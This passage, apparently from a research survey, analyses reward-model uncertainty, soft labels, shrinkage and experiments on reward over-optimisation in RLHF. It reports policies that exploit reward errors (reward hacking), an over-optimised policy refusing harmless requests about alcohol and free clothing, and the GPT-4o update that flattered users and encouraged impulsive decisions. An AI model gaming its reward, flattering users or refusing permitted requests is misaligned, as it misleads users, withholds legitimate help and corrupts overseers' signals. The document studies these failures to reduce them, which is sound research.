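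The Bayesian head had the highest ranking score in most settings but trailed the ensemble of small heads on UltraFeedback. Both methods that keep the language model frozen did much better when they started from a Skywork reward model than from a general-purpose Qwen model. They did worse with Qwen than adapters and dropout, which adjust the network itself. The advantage of the Skywork models suggests that training on millions of earlier preference pairs can matter more than the choice of uncertainty method.

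The calibration error generally stayed below 10 percentage points. The larger the model, the less it gained in the ranking, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. The interval error of the ensemble of small heads rose sharply when the starting model was general-purpose and had 32 billion parameters.

These measures can fail to penalise uninformative predictions. If every pair appears in both orders, as in *RewardUQ*, a model that always predicts 50% has no calibration error. Intervals that are far too wide also have no interval error. The ranking score penalises such vagueness, but it depends on the multiplier, which was 2 for the small heads and dropout and 0.5 for the Bayesian head. Comparing separate intervals can also overstate uncertainty about a pair, because uncertainty about a feature that both responses share cancels in the margin.

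For small samples, the biggest problem is that calibration error is averaged over all test pairs. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated on 9,900 test pairs and off by 30 points on 100 pairs of a rarely labelled kind. If those 100 pairs are grouped separately from the rest, they raise the calibration error by only 0.3 points. *RewardUQ* doesn't report calibration by the amount of relevant training data, so its results don't show whether the intervals widen enough where labels are few. It also leaves out policy training, to judge the uncertainty estimates on their own.

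### How many votes a soft label needs

To test whether a model predicts a split among raters, researchers need items with many votes, which RewardBench doesn't have. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) used 3,113 items with 100 votes each from natural language inference, a task in which people judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The language model had 86 million parameters and had already been trained on this task.

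Kohli drew between 3 and 100 votes for each training item and used the vote shares as soft labels. Kohli then compared the model's predictions on 467 unseen items with the shares from all 100 votes. In the table, KL divergence measures the distance between these shares and the predictions, so lower is better. The last column gives the correlation between predicted and actual disagreement across items.

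| Training target | KL divergence | Correlation with actual division |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label from 100 votes | 0.232 | 0.482 |
| Shares from 3 votes | 0.154 | 0.569 |
| Shares from 10 votes | 0.144 | 0.608 |
| Shares from 20 votes | 0.140 | 0.633 |
| Shares from 100 votes | 0.135 | 0.652 |

Soft labels from three votes predicted people's answers better than majority labels from a hundred votes. They achieved 81% of the possible improvement in KL divergence, but only 51% of the improvement in recognising divided items, which levelled off at 20 to 50 votes. The pattern was similar in a less controlled experiment on 990 conversations that people had judged safe or unsafe, where three votes gave 90% and 62% of the improvement, respectively.

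The network averages out much of the noise in individual labels. The disagreement among three votes on an item has a correlation of only 0.44 with the disagreement among the full hundred. After training on such three-vote labels, the network predicted the disagreement among the full hundred with a correlation of 0.57 on items it had never seen.

Label smoothing helped much less. Across five smoothing strengths, its correlation with actual division stayed between 0.45 and 0.49, about the same as for plain majority labels, because it treats every item as equally uncertain. It did make the predicted probabilities more accurate on average.

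The ranking of the methods can reverse depending on the calibration measure. Against majority labels, the calibration error was 0.036 for hard labels and 0.098 for soft ones. Against the actual vote shares, it was 0.090 for hard labels and 0.031 for soft ones. If 62% of people choose an answer and the model predicts 62%, the model counts as underconfident against majority labels, because the majority label for that item is always that answer. Calibrating a reward model against majority labels could therefore make it more prone to over-trust.

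Kohli also ran Dawid and Skene's method on two sets of safety judgements, and it made the labels far more extreme. On the set where nearly everyone had rated every item, the method assigned 98% of items a single answer with over 99% confidence. With ten votes per item, the KL divergence of the labels from the full vote shares was 4.29, compared with 0.32 for the plain shares of those ten votes. The method treated people as unreliable if they called a conversation safe when most others called it unsafe. As Kohli notes, this comparison assumes that the vote shares are the right target. If the aim is to predict how people will vote, that assumption holds, and estimating reliability in this way increases over-trust.

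The study is limited as evidence about reward models because it used a small classifier and always chose the best stage of training using items that had all 100 votes, which a developer with three votes per item would not have. It also kept the number of items fixed, so it doesn't show whether it is better to buy more votes per item or more items.

### Shrinkage after pooling

If a network already averages over similar pairs, shrinking each label as well may be unnecessary. Kohli comes closest to testing this. In one experiment, Kohli added imaginary votes to every item's counts before training, which is the three-answer version of the beta-binomial estimate. The table gives the KL divergence from the full vote shares. Training on all 100 votes without imaginary ones gave 0.136.

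| Imaginary votes per answer | 3 real votes | 5 real votes | 10 real votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.160 | 0.152 | 0.150 |
| 1/3 | 0.159 | 0.149 | 0.137 |
| 1/2 | 0.173 | 0.154 | 0.138 |
| 1 | 0.209 | 0.176 | 0.145 |

Shrinkage helped more with ten real votes than with three, although it should help most when votes are fewest. With three, the lightest prior made almost no difference and the heaviest made predictions much worse. With ten, the lightest prior brought the result close to that of 100 votes. Part of that gain may be luck, because all these runs used the same model seed, which did worse than average with ten votes and no prior (0.150, compared with 0.144 over five seeds). Kohli adds that the prior's imaginary votes may also help by giving every answer a target above zero.

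Shrinking labels before pooling them can make the network underestimate a preference. Suppose 80% of people prefer the direct answer in each of 100 similar pairs, and each pair has two votes. The raw vote shares average 80%, with a typical error of about 3 percentage points. A Beta(1,1) prior turns zero, one or two votes for the direct answer into labels of 25%, 50% or 75%, which average 65%. The network would then learn a margin of 0.62 instead of 1.39. More pairs would reduce the noise but not this bias.

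For one isolated pair, the shrunken label has a typical error of 21 points, compared with 28 for the plain share. With three similar pairs, the average of the plain shares is more accurate than the average of the shrunken labels. Real networks don't average similar pairs this cleanly, and they can memorise labels, so they probably need more than three similar pairs before plain shares become more accurate. Shrinking towards the network's prediction for similar pairs would avoid the bias, since that prediction would be near 80% in this example.

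This would also explain why shrinkage helped more in PEBS. An ordinary reward model's input doesn't include who cast each vote, so the model cannot learn that a person is a harsh rater. PEBS estimates each rater's harshness outside the network, from data that has not yet been pooled. Small-sample corrections therefore seem most useful for quantities that the network cannot learn, such as a rater's scale or reliability, and for kinds of request with almost no similar pairs. For ordinary pairs, the evidence favours plain vote shares, though it comes from a different task.

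MultiPref would allow a direct test on response pairs. A researcher could keep one, two or three of the four votes on each training pair at random, so that the counts differ, and then train the same reward model on several versions of the labels:

- plain vote shares;
- shares shrunk towards one half;
- shares shrunk towards the prediction of a model that had not trained on the pair;
- shares with constant label smoothing of the same average strength.

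Each version would need its own tuning of the weight penalty and the length of training, because both already shrink the model's predictions. The researcher would then measure log-loss on all four votes of held-out pairs, and repeat the experiment with fewer and fewer training pairs on selected topics. If plain shares did as well as the shrunken ones even on topics with a dozen pairs, pooling would be enough. If the shrunken labels did better as topics had fewer pairs, the researcher would learn how many similar pairs a network needs before developers can stop correcting its labels.

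## Whether these methods reduce over-optimisation

A reward model can predict held-out votes well and still produce a bad policy. Held-out pairs resemble the training pairs, but a policy moves towards whatever scores highest, including kinds of response that no rater has seen. Researchers therefore have to test for over-optimisation by optimising against the reward model and tracking quality.

### How the experiments work

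Most experiments follow the same steps:

1. Choose a gold reward model and treat its scores as true quality.
2. Train a second reward model, the proxy, on preference labels. In fully synthetic experiments the gold model supplies the labels, and researchers may flip some of them at random.
3. Optimise against the proxy, either by best-of-n with a growing n or by reinforcement learning for a growing number of steps.
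4. At each stage, record the proxy score, the gold score and the KL divergence from the starting model.

Best-of-n has a KL divergence of about log n − (n − 1)/n, whichever reward model is used. That is 3.2 for best-of-64 and 8.4 for best-of-12,500.

Random errors in the proxy do not by themselves make quality fall as selection increases. Suppose that true quality and the proxy's errors are independent and normal across responses, each with a standard deviation of 1. As n grows from 16 to 64, the average proxy score of the highest-scoring response rises from 2.50 to 3.31, and its average true quality rises from 1.25 to 1.66. Average quality is half the average proxy score because the shrinkage weight T/(T + V) is 1/2 when both variances equal 1, so half of the gain in proxy score is a gain in quality.

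Quality falls when the reward model's errors are largest among the highest-scoring responses. Suppose one response in 1,000 is bad but gets an extremely high score, perhaps because two raters liked the only answer of that kind. Such a response appears in 1.6% of best-of-16 samples, 6% of best-of-64 samples and 63% of best-of-1,000 samples. Reinforcement learning makes the response more probable each time the policy produces it. A best-of-n test that stops at 64 can therefore miss a flaw that PPO would exploit.

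### Results from 2022 and 2023

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) established this design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters and labelled pairs without random errors. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold reward well:

best-of-n: gold reward = d · (a − b · d)

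reinforcement learning: gold reward = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b). With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak is at a KL divergence of 6.25, or an n of about 1,400. Selecting from more responses than that makes the result worse.

Larger proxies and more training pairs both raised the gold reward. With fewer than about 2,000 pairs, the proxies learned very little. These results are the most direct evidence that collecting more pairs reduces over-optimisation, although the labels came from one perfectly consistent source.

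In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) simulated human raters with 13 prompted language models and flipped a quarter of the resulting labels at random. Policies trained on these labels improved and then got worse, as did policies trained on real human labels. Policies trained on consistent labels from a single GPT-4 prompt kept improving. When the researchers varied the sources of inconsistency separately, they found that the random flips caused most of the over-optimisation.

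Randomly flipping labels has much the same effect as having fewer of them. At a 25% error rate, each label carries about (1 − 2 · 0.25)², or a quarter, of the information in an error-free label. The ablation therefore suggests that a small effective sample can cause over-optimisation even when the errors favour no particular kind of response.

Coste and colleagues used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters to label their data, and also flipped 25% of the labels. Their proxy reward models had about 70 million parameters each. They optimised a policy with 1.4 billion parameters, using PPO or best-of-n with up to 12,500 responses. Under best-of-n, ensembles that used the lowest score or a variance penalty almost eliminated over-optimisation and raised final quality by up to 70% compared with a single proxy. Under PPO, the same ensembles reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL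 penalty prevented it without lowering quality.

Eisenstein and colleagues obtained less favourable results with larger reward models and human preference data. At the same KL divergence, ensembles produced better policies than single reward models, according to both a larger reward model and a prompted language model. But the policies still exploited errors that every member shared, such as the bias towards lists described earlier. Coste and colleagues' ensembles had no shared rater bias to learn, because a gold model supplied all their labels.

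Later experiments used proxy reward models with several billion parameters, and some trained them on real split votes. They also replaced ensembles with single models that predict their own uncertainty. Some of these experiments are harder to interpret because they compare methods at the same training step instead of the same KL divergence.

### Comparing at equal KL divergence

Multiplying every reward by a positive constant c changes the training objective to

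c · average reward − β · KL.

Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant c changes the objective to c · average reward − β · KL. Dividing this by c gives average reward − (β/c) · KL, which has the same best policy. Doubling all rewards is therefore equivalent to halving the KL coefficient.

The methods for combining votes produce margins of very different sizes. In the budget example, where 70% of raters prefer the first response, single votes give a margin of 0.85 and filtering for unanimity gives 2.54. If filtering tripled every margin in this way, a KL coefficient of 0.1 with the filtered labels would let the policy move as far from the reference model as a coefficient of 0.033 with single votes. With the same coefficient, the filtered reward would probably lead to over-optimisation sooner, even though both rewards ranked every response identically.

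A method that lowers all margins in the same proportion, as constant label smoothing roughly does, can appear to prevent over-optimisation, but a developer could get the same protection by raising the KL coefficient. Shrinkage, reliability weights and uncertainty penalties can do more only if they change some margins by a larger proportion than others.

Researchers can separate the two effects by plotting gold reward against KL divergence for each method, or by tuning the KL coefficient for each one and comparing the best results. A method helps if it gives better responses at the same KL divergence from the starting model. Best-of-n avoids the problem because the scale of the scores affects neither its choices nor its KL divergence. Reinforcement learning and best-of-n still need separate plots, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence for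 a similar gain.

### Majority labels, soft labels and lower quantiles

Fang and colleagues tested the reward models they had trained on MultiPref with both PPO and best-of-n sampling. The policy was a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and the proxies had 3 billion. PPO used 20,000 prompts and a KL coefficient of 0.02, while best-of-n selected from up to 64 responses. The gold model, UltraRM-13b, which other researchers had trained on UltraFeedback, scored the results on 500 separate prompts.

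The Bradley-Terry proxies with soft and majority labels and the plain Gaussian proxy performed about equally well with best-of-n, but they differed under PPO. Policies trained with the majority-label and plain Gaussian proxies deteriorated quickly, which the researchers attribute to reward exploitation. The Gaussian models with anchor labels remained stable and were also the best at selecting responses.

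The contrast between majority and soft labels is consistent with the view that majority labels exaggerate agreement. But Fang and colleagues also found that majority labels produced larger reward margins, so the same KL coefficient restrained the majority-label policy less. This difference in scale may explain part of the deterioration. The best-of-n results, which don't depend on scale, showed little difference between the two kinds of label. However, choosing from 64 responses is fairly mild optimisation, so a larger difference could still appear under stronger optimisation.

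Reward scale could also explain why the plain Gaussian model did badly, even though it was trained on soft labels too. Its scale is arbitrary without anchor labels, so a KL coefficient of 0.02 may have been far too weak for it. Repeating the PPO runs with several KL coefficients for each proxy would show how much of the anchored models' advantage came from a better-matched penalty.

A further experiment avoids the scale problem. Fang and colleagues replaced the mean reward r in best-of-n with a quantile of the predicted distribution,

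r + Φ⁻¹(q) · s,

where s is the predicted standard deviation and Φ⁻¹(q) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability q. At the 10% quantile, this subtracts 1.28 standard deviations from the mean, so it works like the uncertainty penalties described earlier.

With the anchored models, selecting responses by a lower quantile led to higher gold scores. This is good evidence that penalising uncertainty helps, since the candidate responses and KL divergence were the same for every quantile, but it doesn't show which kind of uncertainty the penalty corrected. If the predicted variance reflected divided opinions, using a lower quantile may have favoured bland responses, and the gold scores wouldn't reflect that loss because the gold model gives each response only one score.

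### A penalty that delays the decline

Sun, Cheng and colleagues tested PURM, which penalises responses whose reward distributions overlap heavily with those of others. They combined four public preference datasets, then trained proxy reward models based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one half and a separate validation reward model, which stood in for true quality, on the other. They used PPO to train the policy, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, on prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

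With an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model, the validation reward started to fall after about 1,500 steps. With PURM, it kept rising until about step 3,000 and reached a higher peak. An ensemble of five Bradley-Terry models delayed the decline only slightly. An ensemble that uses less compute, with several heads on one network and the lowest score taken as the reward, did no better than a single model.

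The decline showed in refusals of harmless requests. When asked how much alcohol a person could drink per day, the final policy trained with the Bradley-Terry model replied that the question violated principles of personal responsibility. It gave a similar reply when asked how to get clothes for free. The policy trained with PURM answered both questions. Raters who penalise harmful answers may lead a reward model to score refusals highly, and an over-optimised policy then refuses harmless requests.

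The penalty seems to matter more than the predicted distribution. PURM was only slightly better than the Bradley-Terry model when the penalty's weight, λ, was set to zero. The main result used a λ of 10, and a λ of 100 stopped the policy from learning a stable strategy. Developers would have to find a suitable value without a validation model they could fully trust.

The results don't show whether the penalty improves quality at equal KL divergence. Sun, Cheng and colleagues compared the methods by training step, and a policy that improves more slowly will also start to decline later. The higher peak is better evidence, because slower training alone would not raise it. But they don't report repeated runs, which would show how much the peak varies by chance.

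PURM's uncertainty also rose and then fell during training. It dropped sharply between steps 200 and 300, when the reward was climbing fastest. The researchers take this as a sign that the policy had found an effective strategy. The same pattern could appear if the policy had moved to responses with extreme scores, which PURM's overlap measure penalises less. Comparing the uncertainty with the gap between the two reward models at each step would help distinguish these explanations.

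### Rewards built from a few features

A reward model can also resist over-optimisation by relying on fewer features of the text. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) introduces BNRM, which computes the reward as a sum over 1,024 factors. The network predicts how strongly each factor is present in a response and multiplies these strengths by weights shared across all responses. Strengths and weights can't be negative, and a prior pushes many of them towards zero. This is a form of shrinkage applied to features instead of individual pairs. BNRM represents both strengths and weights as distributions, but it doesn't subtract a penalty for uncertainty.

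BNRM's rewards depended much less on response length, which policies often exploit, than those of a Bradley-Terry model. On a set of difficult pairs in which the worse response was usually longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and reward was 0.12 for BNRM and 0.49 for the Bradley-Terry model. BNRM was also more accurate when a quarter of the 40,000 training labels were flipped. It scored 67.6% on RewardBench, compared with 61.1% for a Bradley-Terry model that started from the same Gemma model with 2 billion parameters.

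In a best-of-n test, the Bradley-Terry model's choices worsened as KL divergence increased, while BNRM's remained aligned with the gold reward. This supports the claim that BNRM reduces over-optimisation, because the amount of selection was the same for both models.

The PPO results are weaker. Duan and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter policies and tested them on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction following. They report average gains of 12.2 and 6.6 percentage points over the starting models. But their averages for the starting models do not match the individual scores, and recalculating all the averages changes the conclusion.

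| Starting policy | Before PPO | PPO with five other rewards | PPO with BNRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.5% | 65.9% to 68.6% | 75.0% |
| OpenRLHF-Llama3-8B-SFT | 62.1% | 62.0% to 63.9% | 62.3% |

The second policy barely improved, and four of the five alternatives did better than BNRM. The first policy gained 7.5 points, nearly all of it from two benchmarks. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose from 33% to 72%. PPO on general instructions is unlikely to have taught the model that many facts, so the policy may simply have learned to give answers in the required format.

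Duan and colleagues also compared the first policy with its starting model on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests. GPT-4.1 preferred the trained policy in 50% of comparisons and the starting model in 22%, with the rest tied. Two human experts judged 50 pairs and on average preferred the trained policy in 51% and the starting model in 31%. One of them favoured the trained policy by only 52% to 42%. With so few pairs, the average lead could be due to chance. PPO with BNRM probably helped, but the comparison didn't include a policy trained with an ordinary reward model, so it can't show whether BNRM was the reason.

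### Discounting uncertain rewards in simulated worlds

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) combines two signals during reinforcement learning: disagreement between several networks that estimate an action's long-term value, and disagreement between annotators about its immediate reward. It gives the reward less weight when either is high.

The tests used small grid worlds and simulated walking robots, with three synthetic annotators. Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking than with nine other methods. Safety violations stayed near zero with 10% to 30% random noise in the annotations, but rose steadily with the other methods.

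These tests provide little evidence about language models. A grid world has few actions, and several annotators can rate the same one, but raters never see most of a language model's responses. The method also assumes that the error in a reward has an upper limit that rises with the two kinds of uncertainty. This assumption excludes biases that all annotators share.

### Rater calibration under PPO

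Raj briefly claims that PEBS, which adjusts the scale of the reward scores for each rater, reduces over-optimisation. Raj trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy on PRISM with a Skywork reward model. The uncorrected reward collapsed at KL divergences of 1.0 and above, while the reward corrected by PEBS did not. The difference in a judge's score was 2.16, and its confidence interval excluded zero. The sentence reporting this result omits the KL coefficient, the number of runs, and how the experiment assigned a rater's correction to each prompt.

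PEBS changes a reward r to α · r + β, where β is the rater's offset, not the KL coefficient. If the same rater's correction applies to every response to a prompt, the offset cancels and doesn't affect the best policy. The slope α has the same effect as dividing the KL coefficient by α, so a slope of 0.5 doubles the effective penalty and a slope of 5 reduces it to a fifth.

Different slopes for different raters could still have an effect, because they would let the policy move further on some prompts than on others. Raj estimates that slopes vary across PRISM raters with a standard deviation of about 5 rating points per unit of reward, so the differences could be large. A rater with a steep slope would get a policy that moved far from the starting model, but a steep slope doesn't show that the reward model is reliable for that rater. One of the 1,394 raters had a slightly negative slope, which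 would train the policy towards the responses the reward model scored lowest.

A shared change of scale could explain the whole gap between the two policies if Raj compared them at the same KL coefficient or training step, but it should not explain the gap if the comparison was at the same KL divergence. A simple control would be to train a policy on the uncorrected reward multiplied by the average slope. If that policy also avoided over-optimisation, rater-specific calibration would have contributed little.

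The early collapse is also surprising. If the divergence of 1.0 is measured over whole responses, it is about the same as that of best-of-6 sampling, and optimisation against a strong reward model can normally go much further before collapsing. Unstable training, rather than errors in the reward, might have caused the collapse.

Raj also used the corrected rewards to relabel preference pairs and trained new policies on them with DPO. Accuracy in predicting the preferences of people outside the training data rose by 8.8 percentage points for a Llama model and 12.9 points for a Mistral model, the latter averaged over seven runs. These results don't measure the quality of the responses the policies generate. If relabelling chose the higher-scoring response in each person's pair, the uncorrected reward would have produced the same labels wherever the slope was positive. The gain might then come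 from replacing noisy human votes with a reward model's predictions.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because it had made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

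Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of OpenAI's release checks tested specifically for sycophancy, and it released the update.

This case resembles over-optimisation outside the laboratory. OpenAI trained on a measure of approval, and the model learned to gain approval in a way that made its answers worse. The case also shows that a signal can look useful when a developer adds it but cause harm once it carries too much weight.

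However, the case doesn't show what happens when votes are few. OpenAI did not publish the number of votes, but there were probably many, since about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. It also changed several things at once, including the use of memory and fresher data, and reported no experiment that varied only the number of votes. The voters were not a random sample either, since most users never rate an answer.

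The errors in the votes seem to have been systematic. If users tend to reward flattery, collecting more votes or combining them better would not remove that shared bias. OpenAI could detect the problem more directly by testing for sycophancy, or by asking other people to judge the answers without regard to the user's wish for approval.

### When the gold reward is also a model

All these experiments except the small human comparisons and the grid worlds use a model as a proxy for true quality, which can hide the most important kind of error.

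The proxy and the gold model may share a bias. In the PURM experiment, both learned from halves of the same datasets. If the raters in those datasets preferred long answers, both models probably learned to reward length, and the gold reward would rise as the policy's responses got longer. A falling gold reward shows that the two models disagree, but the responses may not be improving when it rises. Such experiments therefore probably underestimate over-optimisation caused by shared biases and favour methods that only correct random errors.

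Similarity between models can also affect the ranking of methods. Fang and colleagues' gold model learned from UltraFeedback, whose labels come from a language model. Their anchored proxies learned partly from AI judges, while the other proxies learned only from human votes. Some of the anchored proxies' advantage might reflect preferences that AI judges share. A second gold model trained only on human votes would test this.

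A gold model can also be wrong about responses unlike those it was trained on. As the policy moves away from its starting point, both the proxy and gold reward models have to extrapolate, so a decline in the gold reward could reflect the gold model's errors as much as the policy's. Larger models may extrapolate better, but this is not guaranteed.

When the gold model supplies the training labels, as in the experiments by Gao et al. and Coste et al., the simulation also removes real disagreement. Each response has one correct score, and every vote against the better response is an error. This is a reasonable way to study random noise, but it can't show whether a method serves a divided population, because a policy that always gives the majority's preferred response would score perfectly.

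Human judges who did not label the training data can address most of these problems. They would compare the policy's responses with the starting model's at several levels of KL divergence, without knowing which model wrote which. Researchers need about 800 independent comparisons at each level to detect a true win rate of 55% instead of 50% in four out of five experiments. Five levels for each of four methods would take 16,000 comparisons, more than many researchers can afford. They could reduce the cost by using gold models to find where the curves separate, then asking people to judge responses only around those points.

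## What happens to rarely labelled behaviours and rarely heard raters

Experiments on over-optimisation usually report one average quality score for all of a policy's responses. This average can be good even when the policy makes serious errors on the few behaviours that raters have rarely judged.

### Why optimisation favours thin data

Suppose a policy can answer a prompt in 1,000 ways. Raters have labelled 990 of these behaviours 100 times each and the other ten only once. The behaviours' true values are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3. The errors in their scores are also normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 for scores based on one label and 0.1 for those based on 100.

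The standard deviation of the scores is then √(0.3² + 0.1²), or 0.32, for common behaviours and √(0.3² + 1²), or 1.04, for rare ones. On average, the highest of 990 normal draws is 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of ten is 1.54 above it. The top score therefore averages 1.02 among the common behaviours and 1.61 among the rare ones. Although only 1% of behaviours are rare, one of them has the highest score about 83% of the time. The top-scoring behaviour's true value averages only 0.28, compared with 0.97 for the behaviour with the highest true value.

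Shrinkage multiplies each rare score by 0.083 and each common score by 0.9. The top rare score becomes 0.13 and the top common score becomes 0.92, so a common behaviour almost always scores highest. The true value of that behaviour averages 0.92.

Rare behaviours also have most of the lowest raw scores, so the errors cancel out on average. But optimisation moves a policy towards high scores, so underrating one behaviour does not offset overrating another. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes more generally that optimisation can concentrate on responses with large positive errors even if the reward model is accurate on average.

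Shrinkage helps here because rare and common behaviours are compared as answers to the same prompt. But if every answer to an unusual request has only one label, shrinkage doesn't change the order of the answers, and which one ranks first still depends mostly on chance.

Shrinkage also undervalues good behaviours that are rare. A rare behaviour with a true value of 0.9 is among the best available, but after one label its shrunken score averages 0.07. The policy will almost never choose it until raters label it more often.

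### When shrinkage hides harm

Now suppose that raters judge whether behaviours are harmful. On average, 2% of votes say "harmful", and the developer uses a prior worth ten votes. If both raters of some behaviour call it harmful, its estimated harm rate is

(2 + 0.2) / (2 + 10) = 18%.

The estimate would rise above one half only after ten unanimous votes. Using the upper end of the plausible range instead wouldn't help much, because this prior gives only about a 5% chance that the true rate exceeds 40%.

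If harm rates follow this prior, 18% is the right average, but harm may be concentrated in a few behaviours. Suppose that 2% of behaviours are clearly harmful and the rest are harmless, and that raters flag a harmful behaviour 90% of the time and a harmless one 5% of the time. After two flags, the odds of harm are 0.02 · 0.9² to 0.98 · 0.05², which is a probability of 87%.

Estimating the prior's strength from the data doesn't solve this. A beta prior with the same mean and variance as the true harm rates in this second case carries the weight of only about 3.4 votes, yet it puts the flagged behaviour's harm rate at 41%, when the correct estimate is 79%. The beta prior has the wrong shape because it assigns substantial probability to intermediate harm rates, while the true rates form two separate groups.

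Pessimism, by contrast, can only lower a score. Hahami and colleagues prove that their cautious reward never exceeds the mean for any distribution of possible rewards. The table compares the two approaches using the numbers from the first example. The last column subtracts the uncertainty that remains after shrinkage, which is 0.29 for a rare behaviour and 0.09 for a common one.

| Behaviour | Raw score | Shrunken score | Raw score minus one standard error | Shrunken score minus remaining uncertainty |
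|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, one very good label | 2.00 | 0.17 | 1.00 | −0.12 |
| Rare, one very bad label | −2.00 | −0.17 | −3.00 | −0.45 |
| Common, 100 good labels | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

Shrinkage raises the behaviour with the bad label almost to the average of zero. Pessimism on the raw scores keeps it far below average, but a penalty of one standard error still ranks the lucky rare behaviour first. A penalty of two standard errors would correct that. Combining shrinkage and pessimism ranks the well-tested behaviour first but leaves the bad one not far below average. A developer who worries about rare harms could shrink only the scores above the average, or keep a separate list of behaviours that any rater has flagged.

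### What coverage guarantees

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that pessimism can succeed where maximum likelihood fails. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with a limit on the size of the weights. Their method has four steps:

1. Fit the weights by maximum likelihood.
2. Find all the other weights that the comparisons leave plausible. The range is narrow for features that many comparisons test and wide for the rest.
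3. Give each policy the lowest average reward that any plausible weights would assign to it.
4. Choose the policy for which this lowest reward is highest.

With linear rewards, step 3 amounts to subtracting a penalty similar to the Bayesian linear head's uncertainty u. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible responses in which maximum likelihood loses at least 0.1 of the attainable reward on average, however large the number of comparisons n. With high probability, the pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

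The size of the loss depends on coverage, meaning how well the comparisons test the features of the best policy's responses. Coverage of other responses doesn't matter, because the penalty steers the policy away from them. The same guarantee holds with any other policy in place of the best one, so a pessimistic policy should do nearly as well as any policy whose responses the data cover well.

This promises little for rarely labelled behaviours. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, use a simple measure of coverage for a finite set of responses. For one prompt, it is

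C = sum over responses of (target policy's probability)² / (probability in the data).

Suppose that 99% of the responses in the data are in prose and 1% are in code. C is 1/0.99, or 1.01, if the best policy always answers in prose, and 1/0.01, or 100, if it always answers in code. Since the guaranteed loss grows with √(C/N) for N pairs, the same guarantee takes 99 times as many pairs when code is best. The guarantee for plain DPO uses 100 in both cases because it depends on the worst-covered policy. Pessimism therefore gives a much better guarantee than plain DPO when the best answer is common, but no better one when it is rare.

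The size of the penalty also depends on the baseline. Comparisons test only the differences between responses, so a feature that every response shares looks untested, even though it cancels out when responses are compared. To avoid penalising shared features, Zhu and colleagues subtract a reference set of features from those of every response, and suggest using the most common set. Typical responses then get little or no penalty, but unusual ones are penalised for each poorly tested way they differ from the reference, so the choice of baseline matters a lot for users who want unusual answers.

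Zhu and colleagues also suggest that their result helps justify the KL penalty. But if the starting model often writes a response that no rater has judged, a penalty based on label coverage would lower that response's score, and the KL penalty would not.

### Smoothing the labels of rare comparisons

In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) trace over-optimisation to datasets that compare some responses far more often than others. In their example, three responses have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Raters compare the first with the second 1,000 times but with the third only once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the third response has a 27% chance of winning its single comparison. If it wins, the best-fitting margin in its favour is infinite, like pair A's. A policy without a KL penalty will then always choose the third response and get a reward of 0 instead of 1.

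A larger dataset doesn't prevent this if some comparisons stay rare. Suppose each of n comparisons has a 1/n chance of involving the third response. That response will appear exactly once about 37% of the time and win 27% of those comparisons, so the failure happens about one time in ten. Zhu and colleagues prove that its probability is at least 9% for any n above 500. The risk grows with the number of rare responses. If ten of them each had a single comparison with the best response, at least one would win 96% of the time.

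Iterative data smoothing changes the labels during training. It starts with the raters' labels of 1 or 0 and repeats two updates:

1. Adjust the reward model to fit the current labels, with step size α.
2. Move each label a fraction β of the way towards the model's predicted probability.

When a pair has many comparisons, the margin updates faster than the labels, so it comes to match the observed share of votes before the labels change much. When a pair has only one comparison, the label updates faster. The prediction starts at 50%, and the label moves close to that before the margin has grown.

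This behaves more like shrinkage than the implicit penalty on rarely compared responses that Zhu and colleagues describe, because it pulls the margin towards a tie whether the response won or lost. For a pair fitted on its own with small steps, the two updates settle where k − nP = λm, with λ fixed by the step sizes and the size of the dataset. A penalty on large margins leads to the same equation.

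This solves the three-response problem but can create another. If all scores start at zero, the 1,000 comparisons push the first response to about 0.5 and the second to −0.5, while the third stays near 0. The policy correctly prefers the first. Suppose the third response is harmful, with a true reward of −5. It will almost certainly lose its one comparison, but its score will stay near 0. With a KL coefficient of 1 and a starting model that is equally likely to give each response, the policy gives the harmful one about 31% of the time. With the true rewards, it would do so 0.2% of the time.

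Stopping training early has a similar effect. Zhu and colleagues prove that after a single gradient step from equal scores, the margin between two responses is proportional to the difference in their net wins (wins minus losses). Pair B's margin is 20 times pair A's, because the preferred response has 40 more wins than losses in pair B and only two more in pair A. This helps explain why developers often train reward models for one pass over the data. But after that single step, a response that won all five of its comparisons would score below one that won 60 of 110, because the first has five net wins and the second has ten.

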